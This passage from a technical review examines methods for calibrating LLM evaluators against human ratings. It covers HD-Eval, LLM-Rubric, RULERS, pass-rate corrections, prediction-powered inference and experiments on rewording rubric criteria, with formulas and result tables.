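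The results are not evidence for model-generated criteria either, because Yang and colleagues tested only Harvey's rubrics. They have released the answers and the lawyers' choices, so other researchers can test whether generated rubrics predict those choices better than Harvey's. Any such test should control for answer length, because a rubric could otherwise do better just by rewarding longer answers.

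## Adjusting the scores instead of the criteria

If a rubric ranks texts badly because of how it adds up its criteria, as Harvey's legal rubrics may have done, a developer can address this afterwards by fitting the evaluator's scores to human ratings. HD-Eval, LLM-Rubric and RULERS do this for individual texts. Other methods leave the individual scores unchanged and correct only their average.

### What a new scale can repair

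Doubling the evaluator's scores and subtracting five fixed the five-summary example, but rescaling a single score this way cannot correct a wrong order. To correct the order, the developer needs more than one score per text. Suppose an evaluator scores two summaries on two criteria, and people prefer summary B.

| Summary | Fluency | Accuracy | Equal weights | Accuracy counts three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
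| A: fluent, with a false claim | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| B: clumsy but accurate | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Equal weights put A ahead, and giving accuracy more weight puts B ahead. The new weighting works only because the evaluator detected the false claim. If it had given both summaries a 4 for accuracy, A would win with any positive weight on fluency.

### HD-Eval: weights for a tree of criteria

Liu and colleagues built HD-Eval a few months after AutoCalibrate. GPT-4 splits an evaluation task into broad criteria, then splits some of those into up to four narrower ones each, to a depth of three layers. It scores every text from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and a small statistical model combines the scores:

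ŝ = f(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are a text's scores on the n criteria, and ŝ is the predicted human rating. Fitting finds the f that minimizes the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. With linear regression, f has one weight per criterion. Liu and colleagues also tried decision trees, random forests and small neural networks, in which a criterion's influence can depend on the other scores.

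The fitted model also determines which criteria GPT-4 splits further. The method shuffles one criterion's scores among the texts and measures how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling makes little difference, the criterion contributes little, and the method doesn't expand it. GPT-4 isn't given any ratings when it writes the criteria, but the ratings still determine which ones it splits.

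The table compares GPT-4 prompted as in G-Eval with HD-Eval's neural network, which was trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

| Ratings | Pearson, GPT-4 | Pearson, HD-Eval | Spearman, GPT-4 | Spearman, HD-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.538 | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.535 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.567 | 0.616 | 0.590 | 0.638 |
| Data-to-text | 0.425 | 0.490 | 0.356 | 0.411 |

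On SummEval, the Pearson correlation rose by 0.079 but the Spearman (rank) correlation rose by only 0.022. The Spearman gain came entirely from coherence (0.542 to 0.657), while the correlation for relevance barely changed and those for the other two qualities fell slightly. For fluency, Pearson rose from 0.479 to 0.580 while Spearman fell from 0.460 to 0.435, so the network predicted the size of the human scores better without ranking the summaries any better. Much of HD-Eval's gain on SummEval is therefore the kind that a change of scale can produce.

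Removing parts of the method separates the effect of asking about more criteria from the effect of weighting them. These are Spearman correlations.

| Version | SummEval | Topical-Chat | SFHOT (hotels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without decomposition | 0.513 | 0.590 | 0.364 |
| One layer of criteria | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.346 |
| Two layers | 0.534 | 0.624 | 0.356 |
| Three layers | 0.535 | 0.638 | 0.432 |
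| Three layers, plain average | 0.530 | 0.615 | 0.313 |

On SummEval and Topical-Chat, a plain average of the criteria did nearly as well as the fitted combination, so most of the gain came from asking more questions. On the hotel sentences, the plain average did worse than GPT-4 without decomposition, so the gain came from the fitted weights.

The number of ratings needed for fitting depends on the model. With a quarter of the Topical-Chat responses (90 of 360), linear regression reached only 0.519, well below GPT-4 alone. With half of them, it reached 0.617. The neural network reached 0.621 with a quarter, and Liu and colleagues report that 5 per cent (at most 18 responses) was enough for it. They take this as a sign that experts largely share the same preferences.

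The fitted models used factual correctness and richness of content to predict all four Topical-Chat qualities, including naturalness. A model fitted to human ratings will use anything that predicts them, whether or not it is part of the definition of the quality being rated, as with AutoCalibrate's criteria for fluency.

HD-Eval gave mixed results with two small Llama 2 models and seemed to make them much worse at judging how engaging a reply was. That drop probably comes from a misprint, because the paper gives both models the same starting correlations for that quality as GPT-4, to three decimal places.

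### LLM-Rubric: a prediction for each rater

HD-Eval predicts one rating per quality for all raters, while *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) predicts the rating each rater would give. People wrote its criteria, which are nine questions about a conversation. Eight cover matters such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth is about how satisfied the user would be overall. Most have answers from 1 to 4. The evaluator, GPT-3.5, answers each question separately, and the method records the probability it gives to every possible answer.

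These probabilities form a list x, which goes into a small neural network:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

p̂ₐ = softmax((V + Vᵃ)[1; z₂])

The matrices W₁, W₂ and V hold weights that all raters share, and the matrices with a superscript a hold the differences between rater a's weights and the shared ones. The 1 in front of each list lets a layer add a constant. σ is a fixed nonlinear function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships, and softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities. The predicted score is the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities, as in G-Eval.

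Training starts with the raters' answers to all nine questions and then concentrates on overall satisfaction. The training data are 741 sets of ratings by 24 professional annotators, who rated 250 simulated conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. For the test, 13 of these annotators held 223 conversations with the chatbots, each rating their own. The table gives the results for overall satisfaction in those real conversations.

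| Prediction | Root mean squared error | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same score every time | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's answer to the overall question | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| That answer, calibrated for each rater | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| LLM-Rubric without rater-specific weights | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| Network that also sees the rater's own eight answers | 0.289 | 0.717 |

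Before calibration, GPT-3.5 did worse than a constant guess. Calibrating its overall answer alone helped a little, and adding the other eight questions helped much more.

The errors and the correlations don't fit together, however. Hashemi and colleagues conclude from the halved error that LLM-Rubric explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings. On the simulated conversations, a constant guess also had an error of 0.82, so the standard deviation of the ratings must be about 0.82. A prediction that correlates with them at r cannot have an error below

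0.82 × √(1 − r²)

LLM-Rubric reports a correlation of 0.401, which implies an error of at least 0.75, but the paper gives an error of 0.396. At least one of the two reported figures must measure something other than what the paper describes. A correlation of 0.4 means the method explains 16 per cent of the variance, which is the safer estimate of what it achieved.

Removing the rater-specific weights hurt the predictions more than any other change to the network's design. With all nine questions but no information about the rater, the correlation was 0.198, slightly lower than with the overall question alone and a calibration for each rater. Part of the reason is that the test measures how well the network predicts each rater's score for a conversation, so knowing that a rater is generous helps even if the network can't tell a good conversation from a bad one. That part of the improvement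 doesn't help a developer who wants a single score for each conversation.

In the last row of the table, the network also received the rater's own answers to the eight detailed questions, and its correlation with the rater's overall satisfaction doubled. The questions evidently covered most of what mattered to these people, and the weak point was GPT-3.5's answers. Its scores for redundancy, conciseness and efficiency barely correlated with the human scores. A newer model might answer better, leaving the network less to correct.

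Hashemi and colleagues also tried pure score mapping with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting rising function without assuming a particular shape. They applied it to a version of the last network that had no rater-specific weights, fitting a separate function for each rater. The rank correlation on real conversations rose from 0.587 to 0.653. A single rising function could not have produced this gain because it would have kept the texts in the same order, whereas separate functions can change the order of texts that different people rated.

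### RULERS: a fixed checklist and the human distribution

In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (January 2026, substantially revised in May) combine a human rubric with a fitted scale. A model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which then stays fixed so that the evaluator applies the same instructions to every text. The evaluator marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and has to support its marks with quotations. A program checks that the quotations appear in the text.

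In the January version, the items for one quality, such as argumentation, give a score on a scale from 1 to S:

s = round(1 + (S − 1)μ)

Here μ is the average mark divided by 2. Marks of 2, 2, 1 and 1 give μ = 0.75, which on a six-point scale gives 4.75, rounded to 5. If the evaluator can't produce enough genuine quotations, the score is capped below a set threshold. With a threshold of 4, this text would then get a 3 instead of a 5.

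The final stage adjusts the scores in two steps. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, combines the scores for the separate qualities into one number z. Quantile mapping then converts z to the human scale:

g(z) = F⁻¹_human(F_model(z))

F_model(z) is the share of texts that the fitted model scores at or below z, and F⁻¹_human gives the human score at the same percentile. If people gave a 1 or 2 to a fifth of the essays, the fifth with the lowest z also get a 1 or 2. The regression can change the order of the texts because it reweights the qualities, but the mapping preserves that order except for ties.

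Matching the human distribution tends to raise quadratically weighted kappa, the statistic that Hong and colleagues report. If z correlates with the human scores at 0.5, the predictions with the smallest squared error are only half as spread out as the human scores, and their kappa is about 0.40. Stretching them to the full human spread raises kappa to about 0.50 but increases the squared error by a third. Neither choice is wrong, but readers should know that a higher kappa can come with larger errors.

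Hong and colleagues sensibly applied the same final adjustment to the rival methods. The table shows weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and 200 human-scored texts for fitting. Direct scoring puts the whole rubric in one prompt, and CheckEval turns the rubric into yes-or-no questions.

| Texts | Direct scoring | CheckEval | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (school essays) | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
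| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| WebNLG (sentences written from data) | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |

RULERS was far ahead on essays and only slightly ahead elsewhere. With 50 labelled summaries, it did worse (0.281) than both direct scoring (0.362) and CheckEval (0.324).

This control still gives RULERS an advantage, because the rival methods passed only their final score to the adjustment, while RULERS passed all its separate signals and so was the only one that could benefit from new weights. Rescaling a single score was not enough to match RULERS on essays, but the comparison can't show whether the locked checklist and quotations matter more than the reweighting.

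The ablations don't settle this either. On ASAP 2.0, kappa fell from 0.708 to 0.677 without the locked checklist, to 0.683 without the quotations, and to 0.657 without the quantile mapping. All three versions still scored well above the rival methods. All three also kept the regression, so its effect wasn't tested. The drops are no larger than their standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. Since the full method's standard error was only 0.006, the ablations probably used a much smaller sample of essays. The clearest result is on WebNLG, where removing the quantile mapping lowered kappa from 0.614 to 0.504.

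RULERS' results varied little from one checklist to another. When Hong and colleagues had the model convert the same rubric into a checklist five times, kappa on ASAP 2.0 stayed between 0.696 and 0.707. The method uses about 4,800 tokens per essay, compared with 1,400 for direct scoring.

### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often want only a system's overall pass rate. Suppose an evaluator passes 60 per cent of a chatbot's answers, and tests against human labels show that it accepts 90 per cent of good answers and rejects 70 per cent of bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends adjusting the pass rate for these errors with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

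If θ is the true share of good answers, the evaluator passes 90 per cent of that share and 30 per cent of the rest:

p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

Solving for θ gives the general formula, in which q₁ is the share of good answers accepted and q₀ the share of bad answers rejected:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50

Only half the answers are good. For 1,000 answers, the numbers are as follows.

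| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Evaluator rejects | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The correction doesn't change any verdicts. The evaluator is still wrong about 200 answers, and the formula doesn't identify which ones, so it can't help choose answers to show to users.

The size and direction of the error depend on how many of a system's answers are good. This evaluator overstates the pass rate when fewer than 75 per cent are good and understates it when more are. At 75 per cent, its two kinds of mistake cancel out. It also makes systems look more alike than they are. If one chatbot gives good answers 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, their raw pass rates will be 60 and 66 per cent.

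### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction replaces a precise but wrong figure with one that is right on average but less precise. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the evaluator has judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers with human labels. The first term comes from sampling the answers, and the other two come from estimating the evaluator's error rates. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In the example J is 0.6, so the variance is nearly three times the numerator. As J approaches 0, the variance grows without limit.

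With 1,000 unlabelled answers and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the corrected rate is 50 per cent, give or take 10 points (a 95 per cent interval). The raw rate would have been 60 per cent, give or take 3 points, a range that excludes the true rate. Even an unlimited number of unlabelled answers would only narrow the corrected rate's margin to about 9 points, because the error rates would still be uncertain.

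Human labels may therefore be better used to measure the pass rate directly. If people marked 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin of error would be 7 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a pass rate near 50 per cent, the corrected evaluator does better than this only if it is right about 85 per cent of the time on both good and bad answers. None of the seven evaluators they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, met that threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task.

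On Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias from the win rates of six older chatbots, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99 per cent of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluation can combine the evaluator's scores with human labels. The simple mean correction takes the evaluator's mean score and subtracts its average error on a random human-rated sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a confidence interval to this correction. It also works for scores on a scale, since it needs no separate error rates.

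A later version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the evaluator:

θ = Ȳ + λ(p_unlabelled − p_labelled)

Ȳ is the human pass rate on the labelled sample, and the two p's are the evaluator's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. Suppose people pass 51 per cent of the 200 labelled answers, while the evaluator passes 62 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the other 1,000. Judging by the evaluator's scores, the labelled answers were slightly easier than the rest, so the ordinary method lowers the human pass rate to 0.51 − 0.02 = 0.49. The best λ for this evaluator is about 0.52, which gives 0.51 − 0.52 × 0.02, or just under 0.50.

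*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. For the example's 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers, the formulas give these margins.

| Estimate of the pass rate | 95 per cent margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Correction by error rates | 10.3 |
| Human labels only | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.8 |
| PPI++ | 5.7 |

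PPI++ with 200 human labels is about as precise as 290 human labels alone, so the evaluator reduces the number of human labels needed by about 90. This is useful, but the evaluator is far from a replacement for human raters. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is never less precise than the human labels alone, because λ shrinks towards 0 when the evaluator is poor.

Adjusting the scores can help less when there are few human labels. Chen and colleagues estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as evaluators and a tenth of the users' votes as labels. The 90 per cent intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the correction by error rates, which is almost useless, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The comparison didn't include the human labels on their own. For the 41 to 49 labels available per pair of models, the standard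 formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The evaluators were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem to have added nothing to the human labels.

Chen and colleagues show that one λ may not be enough for scores with more than two levels. If an evaluator's 3s correspond to much better texts than its 2s, but its 2s are barely better than its 1s, estimating the human average separately at each level, as in score mapping, gives narrower intervals for the overall average.

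### When the error rates don't carry over

Labelling fresh answers for every new system is expensive. Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator's error rates can be measured once and reused on a new system with a different share of good answers, as long as the evaluator makes mistakes at the same rates. Prediction-powered inference fails in that situation. Suppose the labelled answers came from an older chatbot that was right 70 per cent of the time. The example evaluator would pass 72 per cent of them, an average error of 2 points. Subtracting 2 points from the new chatbot's 60 per cent pass rate gives 58, but the true figure is 50. Correcting by error rates would still give 50.

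The error rates themselves may change, however. Suppose a new chatbot writes so confidently that the evaluator rejects only 50 per cent of its bad answers instead of 70. If half its answers are good, the evaluator passes 70 per cent, and the old error rates turn that into

(0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.67

The two chatbots are equally good, but their raw pass rates differ by 10 points and their corrected pass rates by 17. The correction widens this false difference because it divides by J.

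Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same thing with real models. Two evaluators marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology. The table shows estimates of this difference with Mistral Large as the evaluator.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95 per cent interval |
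|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Adjusting both models' scores with the same error rates gave the wrong model a large lead, with an interval far from the true difference. Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), so no single pair of error rates could fit both. Using separate rates for each model avoided the false lead but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference.

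In maths, where the two models were practically equal, the evaluator's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance. Adjusting both models' scores with the same error rates still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points that appeared statistically significant. With PPI++, the lead was 0.9 points, and its confidence interval included zero.

Fiedler advises reporting J for each system and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals, before relying on shared error rates. This check requires human labels for every system, so sharing the rates saves much less labelling than it otherwise would. The full saving is possible only if the rates prove stable and the developer runs many more evaluations with the same evaluator and systems.

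### Significance tests on uncorrected scores

Researchers often check that an evaluator agrees well with people on a sample, then run ordinary significance tests on its scores for everything else. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this approach produced false positives most often when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent evaluator adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system becomes statistically significant.

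Arawjo adapted nine common tests to prediction-powered inference and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the squared correlation between an evaluator's scores and the human ones should be at least 0.4 for the evaluator to be worth using with these tests, and that an evaluator below 0.2 is too poor to use. The evaluator in the pass-rate example, which is right about 80 per cent of the time, falls just short at 0.375. Arawjo's software gives no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

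Most of these methods assume that the choice of texts for human labelling doesn't depend on earlier results. That assumption fails when a developer tries to settle a ranking quickly by having people compare the most closely matched models first. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to that case, so that the intervals for a ranking stay valid when earlier votes influence which pairs of models people compare next.

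## Two experiments on rewording criteria

Score adjustments compensate for a criterion that evaluators misapply. A developer can instead change how the criterion is worded or presented, which takes less work. Two experiments tested whether this brings evaluators closer to human raters. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave evaluators altered versions of rubrics that people had written for human raters. Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite only the criteria that a panel of evaluators disagreed about.

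Wording affects scores even when the meaning stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 evaluators pairs of instructions that made the same request in different words, and also repeated instructions unchanged. When evaluators rated the coherence of SummEval summaries, they gave the same score 18 percentage points less often after a rewording than after a repeat. On yes-or-no questions about factual accuracy, the difference was 6 points. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that RULERS, which uses a fixed checklist, was less sensitive to paraphrasing than methods that use the rubric's text directly. Almost any rewrite will therefore change some scores, so a change alone doesn't show that the new wording is clearer.

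Weak evaluators can also miss a change of meaning. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria but kept the answers the same, which should have flipped every verdict. Their evaluator, the small and fairly old Qwen2.5-7B, flipped only 17 per cent of its verdicts on one model's answers and 32 per cent on another's.

### Changing rubrics that people wrote

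Huynh and colleagues tested holistic rubrics, where the scorer gives one overall score that takes every criterion into account, and analytic rubrics, where the scorer gives a separate score on each criterion. They tried both kinds on school essays and on chatbot answers to detailed instructions. The essays came from three writing tasks, and people had scored them overall and on four or five criteria, such as ideas or word choice. Three experts had given each of 250 chatbot answers an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about its requirements.

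The rubrics were altered only for the evaluators, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and the human ratings stayed fixed. The analytic rubrics came in three versions. The first put all the criteria in a single prompt, and the second used a separate prompt for each criterion. The third, "edited" version also used separate prompts but added three scored essays (high, medium and low) and background from the raters' instructions. The table shows Kendall's tau between the evaluators' scores and the human scores, averaged over the criteria for each writing task.

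| Writing task | Evaluator | Single prompt | Separate prompts | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (argument) | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| 1 (argument) | Llama | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| 4 (response to a text) | GPT-4o | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| 4 (response to a text) | Llama | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| 6 (response to a text) | GPT-4o | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| 6 (response to a text) | Llama | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

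Adding context and examples to the separate prompts helped GPT-4o on all 13 criteria, by 0.052 on average. Llama's average fell by 0.005, with significant gains on two criteria and significant losses on three. On the ideas criterion of the argumentative essays, GPT-4o rose from 0.474 to 0.552, which Llama had already reached without the edits and did not improve on with them. Context and examples were added together, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

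The precision of these gains is also hard to judge, because Huynh and colleagues computed 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for the differences but report only which ones excluded zero. They widened the intervals to account for comparing three versions of a rubric, but not for testing 13 criteria and two models.

Separate prompts helped Llama more consistently than the other edits did, raising its agreement with people on 12 of the 13 essay criteria, significantly on 11. With GPT-4o, separate prompts were significantly better on six criteria and significantly worse on four. The effect was much larger on the instruction data, where separate prompts raised tau from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama. Both models strongly tended to answer "yes" when they had to answer all the questions about a text at once.

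Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an early judgement influences later ones. They also point out that on two of the writing tasks, when a single prompt covered all the criteria, agreement fell from the first criterion to the third and then partly recovered. This is poor evidence of an order effect, because the same pattern appears when each criterion has its own prompt. The third criterion, language, was probably harder to score.

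Examples had mixed effects on the holistic rubrics. The original essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 scored examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the first task from 0.437 to 0.387, but raised it on the last task from 0.629 to 0.644. Of these two tasks, only the first had examples that came with explanations of their scores, so the explanations may matter more than the number of examples. On the instruction data, going from no examples to three raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama. Neither increase was statistically significant, which suggests that the intervals on this small dataset were wide.

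The paper also concludes that complex rubrics lower agreement, but the evidence is weak. The argumentative essays had the most complex holistic rubric, and GPT-4o's overall scores for them agreed with people less than most of its scores on individual criteria did. On the other two tasks, its overall scores agreed with people more than most of its scores on individual criteria. However, Llama's overall scores for the argumentative essays reached an agreement of 0.576, above all its single-prompt results on the separate criteria. The three rubrics also belong to different writing tasks with different scales, so complexity is only one possible explanation.

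Splitting a rubric also causes a problem when a developer wants one overall ranking. Huynh and colleagues ranked one essay above another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. On the argumentative essays, GPT-4o's combined scores had a tau of at most 0.401 with people's overall scores, compared with 0.437 when it gave an overall score directly.

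Agreement among the human experts made more difference to the evaluator's match with human scores than most of these edits did. On the instruction data, GPT-4o's tau with the average human score was 0.792 where all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 where two did, and 0.220 where all three differed. Answers that everyone scores alike may be easier to judge, but rewording the criteria is unlikely to close a gap of that size.

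The two evaluators agreed more with each other than with people on every essay criterion, whichever version of the rubric they used. Compared with plain separate prompts, context and examples increased their agreement with each other on 12 of the 13 criteria, but Llama's agreement with people fell on seven. An edit can therefore increase agreement between evaluators without bringing both closer to human raters.

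### Adding detail to expert criteria

In the essay experiment, the added material came from existing guidelines and human-scored texts, but a model can also invent the extra detail. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, using long reports that three AI research agents wrote in answer to 101 questions. People had written all 2,593 criteria. Nine annotators and three LLM evaluators judged whether each report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

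Agreement here is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. For each verdict, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the evaluator's verdicts of that kind that people also gave) and recall (the share of people's verdicts of that kind that the evaluator also gave). Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the evaluation more discriminating, but their results don't show that asking a yes-or-no question produces better judgements. The evaluators graded only on a three-level scale. The team then counted "partly" as "not satisfied", which removes every disagreement between those two levels. Random guessing would also score higher with two equally common verdicts (0.50) than with three (0.33), and that difference of 0.17 is nearly as large as the measured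 one, which averaged 0.19.

Removing the short examples that experts had written into the criteria lowered macro F1 slightly, by 0.01 to 0.04. Having a model elaborate the criteria reduced agreement much more. The prompt asked for a single sentence of about 100 words that kept the original meaning but added definitions, examples, boundary conditions and any missing information. For reports by Google's Gemini agent, two-level agreement fell from 0.760 to 0.564. Across the three agents and both scales, agreement fell by 0.15 to 0.22, leaving the two-level results not far above random guessing.

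The prompt may explain the drop. Suppose a criterion requires a report to name a side effect of a drug, and the longer version adds how common the effect is and which patients are most at risk. Annotators applying the short criterion would accept a report that only mentions nausea. An evaluator applying the longer one could reasonably judge it partly satisfied, which counts as a failure on the two-level scale. Sharma and colleagues also attribute the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. They report no confidence intervals, but a drop of this size on thousands of criteria is unlikely to be due to chance.

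A model rewrites criteria better when human scores guide it. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) gave a model its own scores and reasons for a batch of essays, along with the human scores, and had it revise the rubric. They kept a revision only if it improved agreement on a separate set of 100 essays. Starting from the human rubric, revision raised quadratically weighted kappa on held-out essays from 0.26 to 0.46 for the argumentative writing task above, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.56 on TOEFL11, a set of essays by learners of English. Revision helped four of five models on the first dataset and two of five on the second.

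When the model started from a one-sentence instruction to rate the essay, its revised rubric reached 0.48 and 0.64, higher than the rubric it developed from the human one. The procedure resembles AutoCalibrate's revision stage and requires 200 rated essays.

### Rewriting the criteria that evaluators dispute

Han and Kim wanted to improve a rubric without human ratings. They used disagreement among evaluators to find unclear criteria and rewrote them, whereas CalibratedRubric discards such criteria.

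Claude Opus 5.5, the editor, first split the SummEval and USR guidelines into short criteria. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria. Five evaluators then marked a fifth of the texts as passing or failing each criterion. A criterion's disagreement rate is the share of evaluator pairs that disagree, averaged over the texts. For example, if three evaluators pass a text and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.

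The editor rewrote the most disputed criteria for each quality, up to five and never more than half of them. It received the evaluators' reasons and the texts that had divided the panel. It also added examples if the panel had unanimously passed some texts and unanimously failed others. The evaluators then scored the remaining four fifths of the texts with the new rubric.

Adding examples to criteria can raise agreement by itself, so an improvement after such edits wouldn't show that choosing the disputed criteria had mattered. As a control, Han and Kim had the same editor follow the same rules to rewrite an equal number of criteria drawn at random from those it had not selected. Each version had 23 rewritten criteria. In the control, 16 of these had examples, compared with 12 in the main version, so examples alone couldn't explain higher agreement in the main version.

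However, the control rewrote criteria that evaluators already applied alike, so there was little disagreement to remove and agreement could hardly have risen as much. A stricter control would rewrite the disputed criteria without showing the editor what the dispute was about. One of the other versions comes fairly close. The editor rewrote the whole rubric once with no information about disagreement, and agreement among evaluators on SummEval did not improve (Krippendorff's alpha changed by −0.007).

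### The nine planned comparisons

Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses, statistics and tests in a version-controlled file before the evaluation began. Such preregistration prevents researchers from picking whichever measure turns out best. Han and Kim did not use an outside registry, but they list every later change to the plan, such as replacing one evaluator that failed a formatting check.

They planned three comparisons for each dataset. They counted a rise in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 per cent interval excluded zero, but set no minimum size for changes in human agreement. The table shows the changes produced by rewriting the disputed criteria, with intervals in brackets. Human agreement is measured by Kendall's tau on SummEval, macro F1 on HealthBench and Spearman's rho on USR, for the five evaluators combined.

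| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original rubric | Alpha, compared with control | Human agreement, compared with original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | 0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | 0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | 0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | 0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | 0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

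On SummEval, the evaluators agreed clearly more with one another but no more with the experts. No comparison on HealthBench or USR met the preregistered criteria. The intervals for the rise in alpha on USR and the fall in human agreement on HealthBench exclude zero, but neither result was significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. If no effect were real, nine independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive 37 per cent of the time. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. The USR p-value was the third-smallest, so it was multiplied by seven and rose from about 0.01 to 0.070. The HealthBench p-value rose from about 0.026 to 0.155.

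The SummEval result combines two changes, splitting the rubric into short criteria and rewriting some of them. Splitting alone lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480. Rewriting the disputed criteria raised it to 0.494, and rewriting the control criteria raised it to 0.516. The splitting may therefore have hurt and the rewriting may have helped slightly, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

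Agreement with humans was also lower after rewriting the disputed criteria than after rewriting the control criteria on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. The intervals for these differences all include zero, but nothing in the results suggests that the edits that most increase agreement among evaluators also bring them closer to human judgements.

### Agreement on a reading that people don't share

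A clearer criterion can make evaluators agree on the wrong standard. Suppose a rubric asks for only important information, and a summary of a news report about a flood also mentions a flood in 1953. Three evaluators accept the summary and two reject it. The experts would accept it, but the editor, which has no information about their view, adds a rule that background on earlier events is unimportant. All five evaluators now reject the summary. Agreement rises from four of the ten pairs of evaluators to all ten, but the number of evaluators that match the experts falls from three to none.

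If the editor had made the opposite rule, all five would have matched the experts. More generally, let s be the share of evaluators that already read a criterion as people do, and q the probability that the editor chooses that reading. If every evaluator follows the new wording, the expected change in the share that match people is

q − s

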